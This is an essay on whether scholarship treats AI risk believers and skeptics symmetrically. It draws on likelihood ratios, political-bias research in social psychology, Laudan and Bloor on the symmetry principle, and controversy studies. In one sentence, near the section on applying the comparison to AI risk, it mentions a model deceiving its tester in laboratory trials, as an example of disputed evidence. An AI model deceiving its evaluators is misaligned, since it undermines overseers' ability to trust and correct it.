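Suppose a sociologist studies 100 AI risk believers and finds that 60 depend on funding tied to their view, such as a salary from a charity that works to prevent an AI catastrophe. (The figures in this example are invented.) An obvious explanation is that they believe in the risk because their income depends on it.

The quality of that explanation depends partly on people the sociologist did not study. Skeptics can also have a financial interest in their view, for example if they own shares in a company that would lose customers if the public feared AI. Dividing the rate of a characteristic among believers by its rate among skeptics gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how well the characteristic distinguishes the two groups.

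| Skeptics out of 100 who depend on such funding | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a funded person is a believer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% ÷ 60% = 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 60% ÷ 20% = 3 | 75% |
| 90 | 60% ÷ 90% = 0.67 | 40% |

A ratio of 1 means funding is equally common on both sides, a ratio of 3 means it is three times as common among believers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common among skeptics. The last column assumes equal numbers of believers and skeptics. If only one person in ten were a believer, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and a ratio of 3 would raise them to 3 to 9, a 25% chance that a funded person is a believer.

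A study of believers alone finds 60 out of 100 in all three cases. A hundred more such studies would make that figure more precise but would not provide the skeptics' figure needed to calculate a ratio.

Even a ratio of 3 shows only an association. The belief may lead to the funding, because people who already fear AI may look for jobs at organisations that share their fear. Or something else may lead to both, such as living in Berkeley, where a person is likely to meet friends and employers who worry about AI. If 50 of the 60 funded believers were worried before they were funded, funding could explain how at most ten of them came to believe, though it could still make the other 50 slower to change their minds. The same applies to skeptics, since an engineer who thinks AI is safe is probably more willing to join a company that builds it.

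A comparison group also has to come from the same kind of source. If a researcher found believers on a list of grants, where Ahmed's team began, and skeptics in a conference programme, the ratio would be high whatever the truth, because everyone on the first list has received a grant.

### How explanations pile up

If every study of believers or skeptics had the same 30% chance of reporting a social cause for the group's view, such as friendship or money, ten independent studies of believers would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one social explanation. A single study of skeptics would have a 30% chance. Each study would have a 70% chance of reporting no social cause, so the chance that all ten report none would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%.

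Someone who reads all eleven studies will almost certainly learn of a social cause for belief, but probably not of one for skepticism. This difference comes entirely from how many studies examine each group.

The real gap seems to be smaller. On the narrow count in the previous section, six works dealt only with believers and three only with skeptics. If each work again had a 30% chance of offering a social explanation, the probability of at least one such explanation would be 88% for believers and 66% for skeptics.

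A reader can avoid part of the problem by comparing the share of studies on each side that report a social cause, rather than the number. In the imaginary case, the expected share is 30% on both sides. But a single study can only give a share of 0% or 100%, so a very small literature does not provide a usable figure.

The calculation also assumes that studies are independent and equally likely to report a social cause, and the AI risk literature meets neither assumption. Two of the three works on skeptics share an author, and if studies copied one another, ten would be no more likely than one to produce an explanation. The works on skeptics also set out to explain a view, while those on believers mostly did not, so skeptics may receive more social explanations per study. Determining the direction of the imbalance therefore requires reading the studies as well as counting them.

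### How the unstudied view becomes the default

When two groups disagree, researchers can try to explain either group's view. Suppose believers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average and skeptics put it at 1%. A researcher could ask why the believers' estimate is so high or why the skeptics' estimate is so low, and both questions concern the same gap of 19 percentage points. If researchers publish answers only to the question about believers, readers can easily conclude that 1% is what people think when nothing interferes with their judgement. The skeptics' view then seems to need no cause beyond the evidence. Neglecting the skeptics could therefore lead to the kind of explanation that Bloor's symmetry principle forbids.

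Honeycutt and Jussim (2020), in *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research*, give an example that the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld had pointed out. Many studies have found that conservatives are more sensitive to threats than liberals. Psychologists have called this difference a "negativity bias" in conservatives, but they could as easily have called it a "positivity bias" or "motivated blindness to danger" in liberals. All three names fit the same data, but they differ in which group they imply has something wrong with it.

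The same labels would fit the dispute over AI. A psychologist who found that believers were more sensitive to threats could write a paper about anxious believers or one about complacent skeptics. To choose between them, the psychologist would need to know how large the threat is, which is what the two groups disagree about.

Writers also differ in which view they treat as the default. Yampolskiy treats concern as an informed person's normal response and looks for what has gone wrong in skeptics. A sociologist who asks how a community came to take extinction seriously may be treating unconcern as normal. Sometimes one view does depart from the evidence, as researchers who study climate change denial believe their subjects' views do, but a researcher needs grounds for saying so.

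### How social psychologists explain liberals and conservatives

Nobody seems to have tested these mechanisms on AI risk research. The closest evidence comes from social psychology, where researchers have long argued over whether their field treats conservatives unfairly. According to Honeycutt and Jussim, conservatives make up 4% of the members of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the largest professional organisation in the field, but 35% of the American population. Duarte, Crawford and colleagues argued in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015) that this imbalance can steer researchers away from unwelcome topics and lead them to mischaracterise liberals as well as conservatives.

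Viganola, Eitan and colleagues (2018), in *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics*, describe an attempt to measure the result. They collected 846 abstracts of talks and posters from the society's annual conferences between 2003 and 2013, all containing a political word such as "liberal" or "republican". They then asked 934 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each abstract was really about politics. They kept the 306 abstracts that about 60% or more of the raters judged political.

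A new group of 2,560 raters then assessed the abstracts, with titles, dates and authors' details removed. Most raters read 20 abstracts each. Some scored how much the research tried to explain liberalism and how much it tried to explain conservatism, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). Others scored how it characterised liberals and conservatives, from 1 (extremely negatively) to 7 (extremely positively), with 4 as neutral. Half the raters scored conservatism first, in case the order affected their answers. The raters gave 48,960 responses, or 160 for each abstract.

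The researchers found that the abstracts explained conservatives more than liberals and described them more negatively. They measured both differences with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). It was 0.21 for explanation and 0.33 for negative description. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for explaining conservatism would be higher than a randomly chosen score for explaining liberalism about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For negative description, the figure is about 59%. Both differences are real but fairly small, and many individual abstracts must have shown the opposite pattern.

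Liberal and conservative raters agreed on the direction of both differences, which suggests that they weren't just reporting their own politics. Conservative raters were, if anything, less likely to see the differences.

Viganola and colleagues also asked 198 people, 93% of them academics and most of those psychologists or sociologists, to predict the results. The forecasters correctly predicted the direction of both differences but overestimated their size. Their average forecast was 0.41 for explanation, about twice the actual figure, and 0.45 for negative description, about a third too high. After seeing the results, they moderated their views about how biased the field was. They had volunteered through social media and academic mailing lists, so people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to take part.

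Finally, the researchers tested whether journals favoured work that focused on conservatives or made them look bad. They received information about 137 of the 306 abstracts, and 64 of those 137 had been published. Neither the amount of explanation nor its tone predicted whether a study was published or how prestigious the journal was. With replies for fewer than half of the abstracts, they could have missed a modest effect. But the result suggests that the imbalance arose earlier, perhaps when psychologists chose what to study, and that stricter editors would not have removed it.

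In the terms used for AI risk research, the explanation score is closest to an attention gap, and the negative description score is a stance gap. Neither measures asymmetric explanation, such as explaining conservatism by fear and liberalism by evidence. The raters judged how much a study tried to explain conservatism, so a study that presented conservatives' best arguments in detail could have received a high explanation score. The results show that the two gaps can occur together in one field, but not that one causes the other or that either leads to asymmetric explanation.

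### Where bias can enter a literature

Honeycutt and Jussim cite these ratings but add that such a pattern alone "may or may not reflect bias". Conservatives might do more things that puzzle psychologists, or might compare badly with liberals in some respects. To separate bias from accurate description, Honeycutt and Jussim propose checking seven points in the research process: who becomes a social scientist, what they ask, how they measure it, how they interpret the results, which findings they or others suppress, which they cite, and which enter textbooks.

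Their account of the questions psychologists ask illustrates the default. At a 2019 conference, researchers debated whether conservatives and liberals are equally biased or conservatives are more so. Nobody had been assigned to argue that liberals are more biased. That idea may be false, but researchers can't find out without considering it. The comparable question for AI risk is whether skeptics' views depend more on social pressure than believers' views do. Field and colleagues' interviews, which recorded academics' fear of looking like crackpots, are among the few that provide evidence on this question.

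A measure can misrepresent a group even when researchers mean to be fair. Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak found that a scale they used to measure open-minded thinking made religious people look more closed-minded than they were. The scale asked about changing one's "beliefs", by which the researchers meant secular beliefs about facts, but religious respondents probably thought of their faith. Field's questions about terms such as "instrumental convergence" may have a similar weakness, because AI risk believers coined those terms and use them with one another.

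Explanations could pile up faster if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Honeycutt and Jussim describe 17 experiments on racial bias, with more than 13,000 respondents in total, that had gone unpublished until another researcher found them. Taken together, the experiments detected no bias against Black people among white respondents. Politics may not be why they went unpublished, since studies that find no effect are hard to publish on any subject, although these experiments did find that Black respondents favoured Black people. Similarly, a sociologist who found that AI risk believers and skeptics had much the same friends, incomes and education would have learned something important, but might struggle to publish it.

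Citations affect which published studies people remember. One experiment with 127 participants found that academic scientists favoured men in hiring, and it received 1,470 citations between 2015 and late 2019. A paper reporting five experiments with 873 participants found a preference for women and received 194 citations over the same period. If scholars cite one finding seven times as often as its opposite, readers will see it far more often, even though each side has one paper. Counting papers, as the previous section did for AI risk, misses this kind of imbalance.

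Honeycutt and Jussim chose these examples to support their case, and some of their other examples come from the study of stereotypes, where Jussim has long defended a minority position. Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, by contrast, reports a study that found no serious evidence of liberal or conservative bias in the replicability, quality or impact of psychological research. The finding on impact conflicts with Honeycutt and Jussim's account, and a broad analysis should probably count for more than selected pairs of papers. The finding on quality is easier to reconcile with their account, because each study in a field can be sound even if researchers ask more questions about one group than the other. Honeycutt and Jussim themselves say that a literature can be politically biased whether or not any individual researcher is.

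### Testing both sides in the same way

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared bias on both political sides, which a study of only one side cannot do. Democrats and Republicans tend to accuse each other of bias. When the researchers asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average member of each party, each side thought it fitted the other much better. Psychologists had mostly suspected conservatives of being more biased. Since at least 1950, some have linked conservatism to rigid thinking and a dislike of new or threatening information, and psychologists have developed no research tradition of comparable size around the opposite claim.

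Ditto and colleagues compared the two groups by gathering experiments that used matched information. In a typical example from 1979, people who supported or opposed the death penalty judged the quality of research on whether it deters murder. The researchers had invented two versions of each study, with the same methods but opposite results. A person who rates the methods as better when the results are welcome shows partisan bias. Because supporters and opponents judge the same material, an experimenter can measure each group's bias and compare the two.

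Ditto and colleagues' searches produced more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations, but only 48 articles met their criteria. They excluded experiments on one political group alone, since these provide no comparison. Only 11 of the 48 articles gave enough information to calculate separate results for liberals and conservatives, so they asked the other researchers for their data. They could not get it for ten articles. The final analysis covered 51 studies with 18,815 participants.

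Liberals and conservatives were both biased, by almost the same amount. On a scale where 0 means no bias, liberals averaged 0.235 and conservatives 0.255. The average difference within studies was 0.009, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

A psychologist who had tested only conservatives would have accurately found an average bias of 0.255 and might have attributed it to something about conservatism. Testing liberals too shows that this explanation is unnecessary, at least for this form of bias. This case resembles the invented example in which 60 of 100 people on each side depend on funding.

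Individual studies varied a great deal. In one experiment on gun control, conservatives scored 0.352 and liberals 0.072. In another on the same subject, liberals scored 0.270 and conservatives scored −0.248, meaning they rated the liberal-friendly material higher. Researchers who had only one of these studies could have confidently concluded that conservatives were more biased, or that liberals were, depending on which study they had. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true difference could plausibly range from 0.175 in one direction to 0.175 in the other, depending on the study, so near-equality on average does not mean equality on every topic.

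The results do not overturn the older research on conservatism either. Much of that research compared conservatives with liberals on general traits such as the need for order, while Ditto and colleagues measured how people judge particular pieces of information. Conservatives could have a greater need for order than liberals and still be no more biased when they read a study.

### The charge of false equivalence

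In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) argued that Ditto and colleagues had been too quick to treat the left and the right as alike.

Baron and Jost first objected to the choice of studies. Most of the experimenters had wanted to show that partisan bias exists, not to compare liberals with conservatives. Baron and Jost thought these researchers had therefore picked topics and methods that would avoid producing a difference between the two groups. Equal bias is unsurprising if experimenters choose topics because both sides care equally about them.

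*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) answered that a fair comparison requires topics on which both sides have a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. Two groups with equally strong feelings need not be equally biased, since one might judge a policy on its content while the other followed its party. Ditto and his co-authors also thought that researchers with no stake in the comparison were less likely to have distorted it, and they pointed out that the studies covered abortion, gun control, health care and global warming, among many other subjects. This is a good defence of the comparison as a test of how people respond under similar conditions, but it does not show that the topics represent political life as a whole. They doubted that anybody could draw up a representative list.

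Baron and Jost also questioned whether the experiments had measured bias. It can be rational to judge new information in light of existing beliefs. A physicist who reads that somebody has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the experiment before doubting the laws of physics. Someone with good evidence that the death penalty does not deter murder may also be right to distrust a study that says it does.

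The reply relies on Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Earlier beliefs therefore properly affect the final odds. But Ditto and his co-authors argued that people should judge the strength of the evidence partly by independent standards, such as whether a study had a control group. People who judge it only by whether it agrees with them will dismiss every unwelcome finding, however good, and never learn that they were wrong. For this reason the analysis left out experiments that measured only general attitudes and used those in which people judged the information itself.

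Some of their examples are convincing, because prior knowledge can hardly justify the judgements people made. In one experiment, people were more likely to accept an unclear mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate. In another, they thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. Ditto and his co-authors admitted that other cases are less clear, because a person who knows little about a policy may reasonably rely on a trusted party's endorsement. They also asked 401 people whether results like these showed bias, and more than 90% said yes for each kind of result. The survey shows what most people mean by bias, but it can't settle whether a response is rational.

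The broadest disagreement was about accuracy. Baron and Jost thought it made no sense to discuss bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. They argued that good habits of thought are more common among American liberals than conservatives, and rejected the idea that psychology must have a liberal bias. They also thought that a finding that both sides are the same can itself be a distortion, because researchers may be more comfortable reporting it.

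Ditto and his co-authors agreed that a preference for equivalence would be as harmful as a preference for either side. But they distinguished accuracy, which concerns what people believe, from rationality, which concerns how they form those beliefs. Liberals could hold more accurate beliefs because they reason better, because they choose better sources, or because the media they happen to follow are more reliable. A researcher can know which side is right without knowing which of these is the cause. They added that finding the two sides psychologically similar did not mean they were morally equal.

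Ditto's distinction supports the symmetry principle, since a researcher who knows whose beliefs are true still has to find out how people formed their beliefs. Baron and Jost's objection is a reason not to expect the answer to be the same for both sides.

### How far the comparison reaches AI risk

The missing comparison group is a logical problem, so it applies to AI risk as much as to politics. Matched tests also seem suitable for AI risk, because believers and skeptics often disagree about the same experiments. When a model deceives its tester in a laboratory, a believer may see a warning where a skeptic sees a badly designed trial. None of the studies in the earlier table gave both sides evidence with identical methods and opposite results. Field's survey came closest by assigning texts at random, but none of the texts offered reassurance about existential risk. So he could test whether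 warnings changed people's views, but not whether skeptics resisted them more than believers would have resisted reassurance.

The forecasting result is a reason for some caution about complaints of unfairness. Academics were right that their field treated conservatives and liberals differently, but they exaggerated the difference. People who think that scholars have singled out believers or technology executives could likewise be exaggerating a real difference. Nobody knows whether this error occurs in this field, because nobody has both collected predictions and rated the work.

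Rating it would also be harder. Viganola and colleagues had 306 abstracts from one organisation, whereas the narrow count of studies on views of AI risk came to about a dozen. A difference of 0.21 or 0.33 would be almost impossible to detect in so few studies. Psychologists also know roughly how their profession votes, but the studies of AI communities give little idea of how many of the scholars who write them fear a catastrophe.

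The pattern may also be different. In social psychology, the less common group within the profession received both more explanation and worse treatment. In AI risk research, outside scholars have mostly studied believers, while opponents of skepticism have done most to explain it. Because of that difference, we can't infer from psychology that believers must be treated worse. There is more reason to expect accounts of both groups to be distorted, by neglecting people's reasons and focusing instead on the believers' community or the skeptics' mistakes.

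Liberals and conservatives also differ over values, many of which no experiment could prove right or wrong. The dispute over AI is largely about what will happen, and events may show that one side was mistaken. This makes Baron and Jost's emphasis on accuracy more attractive for the AI dispute, although nobody can yet use accuracy to decide whose belief needs a more critical explanation.

Viganola and colleagues asked their forecasters whether the imbalance came from scientists' politics or from real differences between conservatives and liberals, but the ratings of abstracts could not show which. Psychologists may have written more about conservatives because there was more to explain. Scholars of AI could give the same reason for writing more about believers.

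## The case that uneven attention is deserved

Uneven attention is a fault only if believers and skeptics deserve about the same amount. Some scholars have explained why they chose to study believers, and others have made general arguments about method that could justify the choice.

### Influence and "studying up"

Shazeda Ahmed came to AI safety through her research on China. Her doctoral work was on the country's social credit system, and she later studied the claim that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she explains that the claim was becoming one about a race to build AGI. She says some people think AGI is essential to solving every social problem, while others call it pseudoscientific fiction. The first view was gaining ground and attracting "far more funding" than work on the everyday harms that AI already causes.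 She wanted to know why, and what motivated the communities behind it.

Ahmed also thinks these communities reach the public through channels that few people notice. She told UCLA DataX that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some fellows arrive with assumptions from AI safety. By her estimate, about a fifth of the people on TIME magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field, so a reader who knows little about AI might take their views for the consensus. Politico made a similar complaint about government in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky had run, was funding an organisation that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. If a small group that most voters have not yet heard of can shape the law, voters have good reason to ask how its members reached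 their conclusions.

The anthropologist Laura Nader gave the classic argument for studying influential people in her 1972 essay "Up the Anthropologist". She observed that researchers in the United States had written a great deal about the poor and very little about the upper classes, and she urged anthropologists to "study up". One reason was scientific, since anyone trying to explain poverty should also ask why other people are so rich. Another was democratic, since citizens can't control institutions they don't understand. She expected colleagues to object that powerful people would refuse to be studied, and replied that anthropologists have had to win people's trust everywhere they have worked.

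By this test, industry optimists deserve at least as much study as believers. Ahmed's own explanation supports this, because the view she says attracts the money, that AGI is essential to solving society's problems, is much closer to Altman's than to that of Soares, who wants nobody to build it. She could reply that the people building AI and the people worried about it came from the same circles, as Gebru and Torres argue. That is true of some laboratories, but not of Huang or Zuckerberg.

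The sums of money involved are another reason to study the industry. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House that they intended to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years through a project called Stargate. That money would pay for computers rather than for spreading ideas, so political spending is a fairer comparison with grants for AI safety. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Those initial commitments were more than a third of the roughly $270 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to safety research in eight years.

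Optimists have had access to policymakers too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI at the start of President Trump's second term, and said in August 2025 that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. But believers have wealthy allies. Anthropic, whose chief executive fits the definition of a believer, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

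Influence is therefore a good reason to study Amodei, Huang, Andreessen and Open Philanthropy's grantmakers. It is a weaker reason to study new members of campus groups or ordinary LessWrong users, who are among the people researchers have described. They matter if they later become influential, as some have, but Nader's argument gives no reason to study them rather than a young engineer at Nvidia.

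### A new movement and an old default

A researcher might also prefer to study believers because their movement is new and well defined. Its forums keep old posts and its members remember joining, so a sociologist can trace how a belief spreads and compare what people wrote before and after an event. People who are not alarmed by AI seldom leave such a record.

Disputes make such research easier still. Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, point out that a controversy exposes social processes normally hidden in laboratories and offices, because opponents attack each other's assumptions and routine procedures. They also warn that studying only controversies may give researchers an unrealistic picture of everyday science.

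The best reply is that ordinary opinions also have social causes, which a researcher can find. In her account for UCLA DataX, Ahmed gives an example from the history of the arms race idea. In the 1980s Japan planned a national AI programme to make up for a shrinking workforce and help care for old people. She says people in the American military and at Stanford presented it, with little evidence, as an attempt to build a military AI that would take over the world. The story helped raise money for the Pentagon's research agency. Funding collapsed soon afterwards, and she thinks people forgot the episode until they began to say the same things about China. If she is right, institutions promoted the belief that America must build AI quickly, and benefited from it. Many people who aren't worried about AI hold that belief, and so do some who are.

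A default opinion is also easier to study through a specific example. Evelleen Richards, a historian of science, took this approach when she examined the claim by the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that large doses of vitamin C can help control cancer. She compared doctors' evaluations of vitamin C with their evaluations of 5-fluorouracil, a conventional drug whose value was disputed, and interferon, which many people then hoped would be a wonder drug. A leading cancer specialist who had tested vitamin C told her that the first part of her paper was admirably written and fairly objective. He called the second part, which treated orthodox cancer research in the same way, a diatribe. He objected to social and economic explanations of his own profession's practices but not of the case for vitamin C.

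The preference for new movements doesn't justify neglecting accelerationists either. E/acc is newer than AI safety (MIRI dates from 2000), and it has a name, a founder, a slogan and a large archive of public posts. Novelty may explain why scholars wrote about effective altruists before they wrote about confident engineers, but by the same reasoning they should have turned to e/acc by now.

### Laudan and Bloor on when a belief needs a social cause

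The philosopher Larry Laudan offered a more principled defence of unequal treatment. He thought sociologists should explain a belief by social causes only when its holder's reasons fail to explain it. On this view, sociologists don't need to explain why a mathematician accepts a valid proof.

Feher (1996), a philosopher in Budapest, sets out his reasoning in a paper that attacks it. Laudan first divided Bloor's symmetry principle into three claims, about true and false beliefs, rational and irrational beliefs, and successful and unsuccessful ones. His argument against the claim about rational and irrational beliefs has these steps:

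- A belief is rational if the person can give reasons for it and can show that they had those reasons before they adopted it.
- A researcher can explain such a belief by describing the person's other beliefs and how they reasoned from them.
- An irrational belief has no reasoning behind it, so a researcher has to explain it by something else, such as social pressure.
- Rational and irrational beliefs therefore need different kinds of explanation, and the symmetry principle is wrong about them.

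Someone who thinks the case for AI catastrophe is weak could argue that skeptics' reasons already explain their skepticism, and so look for social causes only among believers.

Bloor replied that Laudan changed the meaning of "rational" partway through his argument. As Feher quotes him, the word begins as a description and ends as an evaluation, and it also shifts from applying to individuals to applying to groups. In the AI risk debate, both sides are rational in the descriptive sense. Soares can say what convinced him, and LeCun can say why he expects machines to lack a drive for power, so Laudan's rule gives sociologists no more reason to study one man than the other. In the evaluative sense, the rule favours studying believers only if their reasons are bad and the skeptics' reasons are good, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

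In the earlier example, believers put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and skeptics put it at 1%. If the evidence available today justifies a figure of 1%, sociologists following Laudan's rule would study the believers. If it justifies 20%, they would study the skeptics. If it justifies 5%, both groups need a social explanation, because believers are four times too high and skeptics five times too low. A researcher therefore has to know the right figure, at least roughly, to apply the rule. Yampolskiy, who is sure that the danger is great, could use the same rule to justify studying only skeptics.

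Bloor also denied that a person's reasons end the inquiry. Laudan had suggested that Walter Charleton, a seventeenth-century English physician, might have accepted the view that nature is a kind of machine simply because it was better than the alternatives, as Charleton argued over 400 pages. Bloor agreed that this was possible, but said a historian would still have to find out what Charleton thought it was rational to take into account, and why he judged differently from the people around him and from his younger self. Similarly, a complete list of Hinton's reasons for worrying about AI doesn't explain why Jordan, who can recite the same argument, doesn't believe it.

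Feher thinks Laudan's contrast between beliefs with reasons and beliefs without them is false, because practically everyone has reasons. She borrows another philosopher's example of someone who believes there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. That person has reasoned, though badly. If Laudan counts the belief as rational, almost any belief qualifies and sociologists have nothing left to explain. If he doesn't, he must say what makes a reason good enough, and people in different periods have answered that differently. Kepler thought the moon's attraction caused the tides, and Galileo rejected the idea as occult nonsense. If historians followed Laudan's rule and counted only good reasons, they would have had to explain Kepler's belief by social causes while it looked irrational and by reasons once it turned out to be right, although how he came to believe it had not changed.

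The same would happen with AI. If an AI system caused a catastrophe in 2035, a believer's reasoning in 2026 would look better even though it hadn't changed. Whether someone had reasons at the time doesn't depend on later events, so Laudan could avoid the problem by going back to his descriptive definition, but then his rule would no longer single out believers.

Other philosophers have rejected his rule altogether. *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) argues that it has absurd consequences. Still, Laudan's complaint applies to some research on AI risk. A study that describes a person's friends and funding but leaves out their arguments may miss the cause that mattered most. Freedman (2005) describes Bloor's programme as a purely descriptive account of how people acquire beliefs, and such an account is incomplete if it leaves out a person's reasons.

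Laudan also accepted that sociologists could usefully ask why a culture counts certain things as good reasons. This question suits AI risk well, because the two sides disagree about both the danger and what a laboratory trial can prove. A sociologist could ask where each side's standard of evidence came from without deciding which standard is better.

### Whether even-handed study helps the weaker side

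Scott and colleagues doubt that a researcher can treat two sides alike and stay neutral. Each of the three had tried to study a scientific dispute even-handedly, and they found that a symmetrical study is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". The respected side has the most to lose because people usually accept its claims without asking about their social causes, while the other side gains from being taken seriously.

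Pam Scott studied a dispute over an Australian laboratory for animal diseases. In 1981, farmers learned that its operators had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. If the virus escaped, Australia could have lost its export market for meat. The laboratory's supporters called the farmers irrational and emotional, but Scott showed that the supporters' own decisions had depended on values and politics. Although she had no stake in the outcome and had tried to stay out of the argument, farmers' groups then invited her to speak, and the supporters accused her of deciding on her conclusion in advance.

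Brian Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Sociologists had already written dozens of papers about it. In nearly all of them, they assumed that fluoridation was right and asked only why people opposed it. They described the opponents as less educated, older and more conservative, and explained their views by alienation or confusion. Some also advised campaigners for fluoridation. "How to lose a fluoridation referendum", for example, explained what supporters should avoid.

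Martin treated both sides the same way, but opponents responded more often than supporters. He interviewed eleven leading supporters and six leading opponents in Australia and sent them all a draft. Five of the opponents commented, some quite critically. Only two supporters replied, one to say he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask that his name not appear in it. Later, all three opponents he approached commented on his book manuscript, but only four of twelve supporters did.

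Scholars could use these experiences to defend uneven attention. If a balanced study always favours the less credible side, a researcher who thinks that side is wrong and dangerous has a reason not to write one. Researchers who regard talk of extinction as a distraction could fear that a respectful study of believers' reasons would make believers look like serious scientists. Believers could have the same fear about a respectful study of Andreessen. Scott and colleagues don't recommend one-sided research, and they criticise the fluoridation literature for being one-sided. But they conclude that neutral social analysis is a myth, and without a neutral standard it is harder to call anyone's choice of subject unfair.

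Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, accepted nearly all of the argument against neutrality but rejected its conclusion. Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, had studied parapsychologists, who investigate telepathy and similar phenomena, and had seen them use his work to support their cause. He agreed that participants will always think a neutral researcher is on the underdog's side. But he distinguished how researchers work from how their results are used. A physicist who fears nuclear weapons may leave the field, he wrote, but the fear doesn't change how the physicist does an experiment. In the same way, a sociologist can treat both sides alike and still regret who benefits. He also thought it unwise for sociologists to give up the claim to neutrality, because governments already dismiss unwelcome research on poverty and unemployment as ideological, and agreeing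 that all research takes sides would make this easier.

Scott and her co-authors replied to Collins that a researcher who knows which side a method will help is not neutral in choosing it. They also argued that the method affects the evidence, because one side stops cooperating when it sees what the researcher is doing. The second argument is more serious because Collins cannot answer it by separating a study's use from its quality. A study with full access to one side and almost none to the other is a worse study, whatever the researcher intended.

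Richards's work on vitamin C shows how this can happen. Pauling and Cameron let her search their private files for several months and copy whatever she wanted. On the other side, the editor of the New England Journal of Medicine and the director of the National Cancer Institute were both too busy to see her, though the director sent a stand-in for an hour. She thought this biased her evidence, but not necessarily in Pauling's favour. Because the vitamin's supporters had been more open, readers could see their private motives in detail but not those of their opponents, so the opponents might seem freer of such influences and the supporters less rational.

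Believers may be easier to study because their forums are more accessible than companies' internal discussions. A researcher who uses what is available may therefore have a detailed account of the social life behind the believers' view but only public statements of the skeptics' view.

The three cases are too weak to show that symmetry "almost always" helps the weaker side. Scott's first important contact was an opponent of the laboratory, and Martin had a colleague who was a prominent critic of fluoridation, so these connections may partly explain the friendly reception. Scott and colleagues also describe an apparent exception. Two sociologists claimed a symmetrical approach to laetrile, an alternative cancer treatment, and the American Cancer Society used their work against the treatment. Scott and colleagues say that these sociologists separated facts from values too sharply to be really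 symmetrical. That may be correct, but if a study counts as symmetrical only when it helps the weaker side, no case could contradict the theory.

The theory also applies only when one side is clearly the underdog, and neither side is in the AI dispute. Health authorities supported fluoridation, and leading cancer specialists rejected vitamin C. Believers in AI risk include a Nobel laureate and the head of a leading company, and skeptics include a Turing Award winner and the head of Nvidia. Someone who predicts extinction may look like a crackpot in some university departments, but might have an easier time at a gathering of safety researchers in Berkeley than someone who laughs at the idea. A balanced study could therefore help believers with one audience and skeptics with another, and its author would have trouble predicting which effect would be larger.

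Researchers can at least say where they stand. Martin returned to the subject in *Captivity and Commitment* (1998), observing that most of the science-studies scholars he had met were highly committed to social causes, to methods or to their own careers. He thought they seldom admitted this in print, although they often wrote about the need to examine themselves.

### Why climate research has concentrated on doubters

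Research on beliefs about climate change is probably the best-known modern example of uneven attention that many scholars think is justified. Social scientists have written extensively about why some people doubt that human activity is warming the planet. They have written much less about why others accept it, although few of those who do have examined the evidence themselves.

The American sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap did much of the early work. In 2000 they analysed documents in which conservative think tanks disputed that global warming was a problem, and in 2003 they described how the conservative movement had helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. In their 2011 paper "Cool dudes", they used ten years of opinion polls to show that conservative white men were more likely than other American adults to deny climate change. The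 polls asked everyone the same questions, so this study had the comparison group that much research on AI risk believers lacks.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway focused on a few prominent scientists and showed that some of the same physicists had questioned the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Several had worked on weapons during the Cold War. Oreskes and Conway explained their behaviour mainly by a political conviction that environmental regulation was a step towards socialism.

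The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen explained three of these men differently: Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, who founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington. In a 2008 article, she argued that they belonged to an elite of physicists who had enjoyed great prestige and influence after the Second World War. Environmental science and the public's new suspicion of technology threatened both their standing and their idea of progress. Lahsen argued that by attacking climate science, they were defending their picture of science and of themselves, and that industry money was too simple an explanation for such people.

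Lahsen also spent years among climate modellers, who mostly accepted the consensus. She reported in 2005 that some were reluctant to dwell on their models' weaknesses, partly because they had invested so much in the models and partly because they feared helping the doubters. She looked for the influence of careers and loyalties on both sides, and she didn't conclude that the modellers were wrong about warming. Historians and sociologists have also written about the making of climate data and the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scholars have studied the consensus extensively as a scientific achievement, but much less as a belief that might have the same sorts of causes as doubt.

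Power explains only part of the pattern. The Marshall Institute had access to the White House, and the think tanks that McCright and Dunlap studied helped to change national policy. But most of the conservative white men in the opinion polls had no more say over climate policy than their neighbours. Governments and companies that accept the consensus are also very powerful, yet few scholars have asked what social causes led them to accept it.

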